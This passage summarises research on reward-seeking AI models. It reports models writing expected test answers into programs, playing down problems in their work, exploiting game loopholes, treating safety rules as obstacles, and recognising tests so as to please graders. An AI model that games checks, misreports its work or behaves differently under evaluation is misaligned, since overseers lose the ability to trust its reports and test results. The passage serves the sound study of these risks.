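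Pessimists point to the behaviour of models already in use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program or playing down problems in their work. It describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a motive to do well in training and evaluations. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four games with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when breaking a safety rule yields more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can lead a model to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want.

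Højmark and colleagues argue that penalising a reward-seeking model's misbehaviour in further safety training may teach it only that graders punish that behaviour in that situation. Better test results would then be weak evidence that its goal had changed. Some models already recognise tests for reward-seeking and choose what the user wants because they expect the grader to reward that choice.
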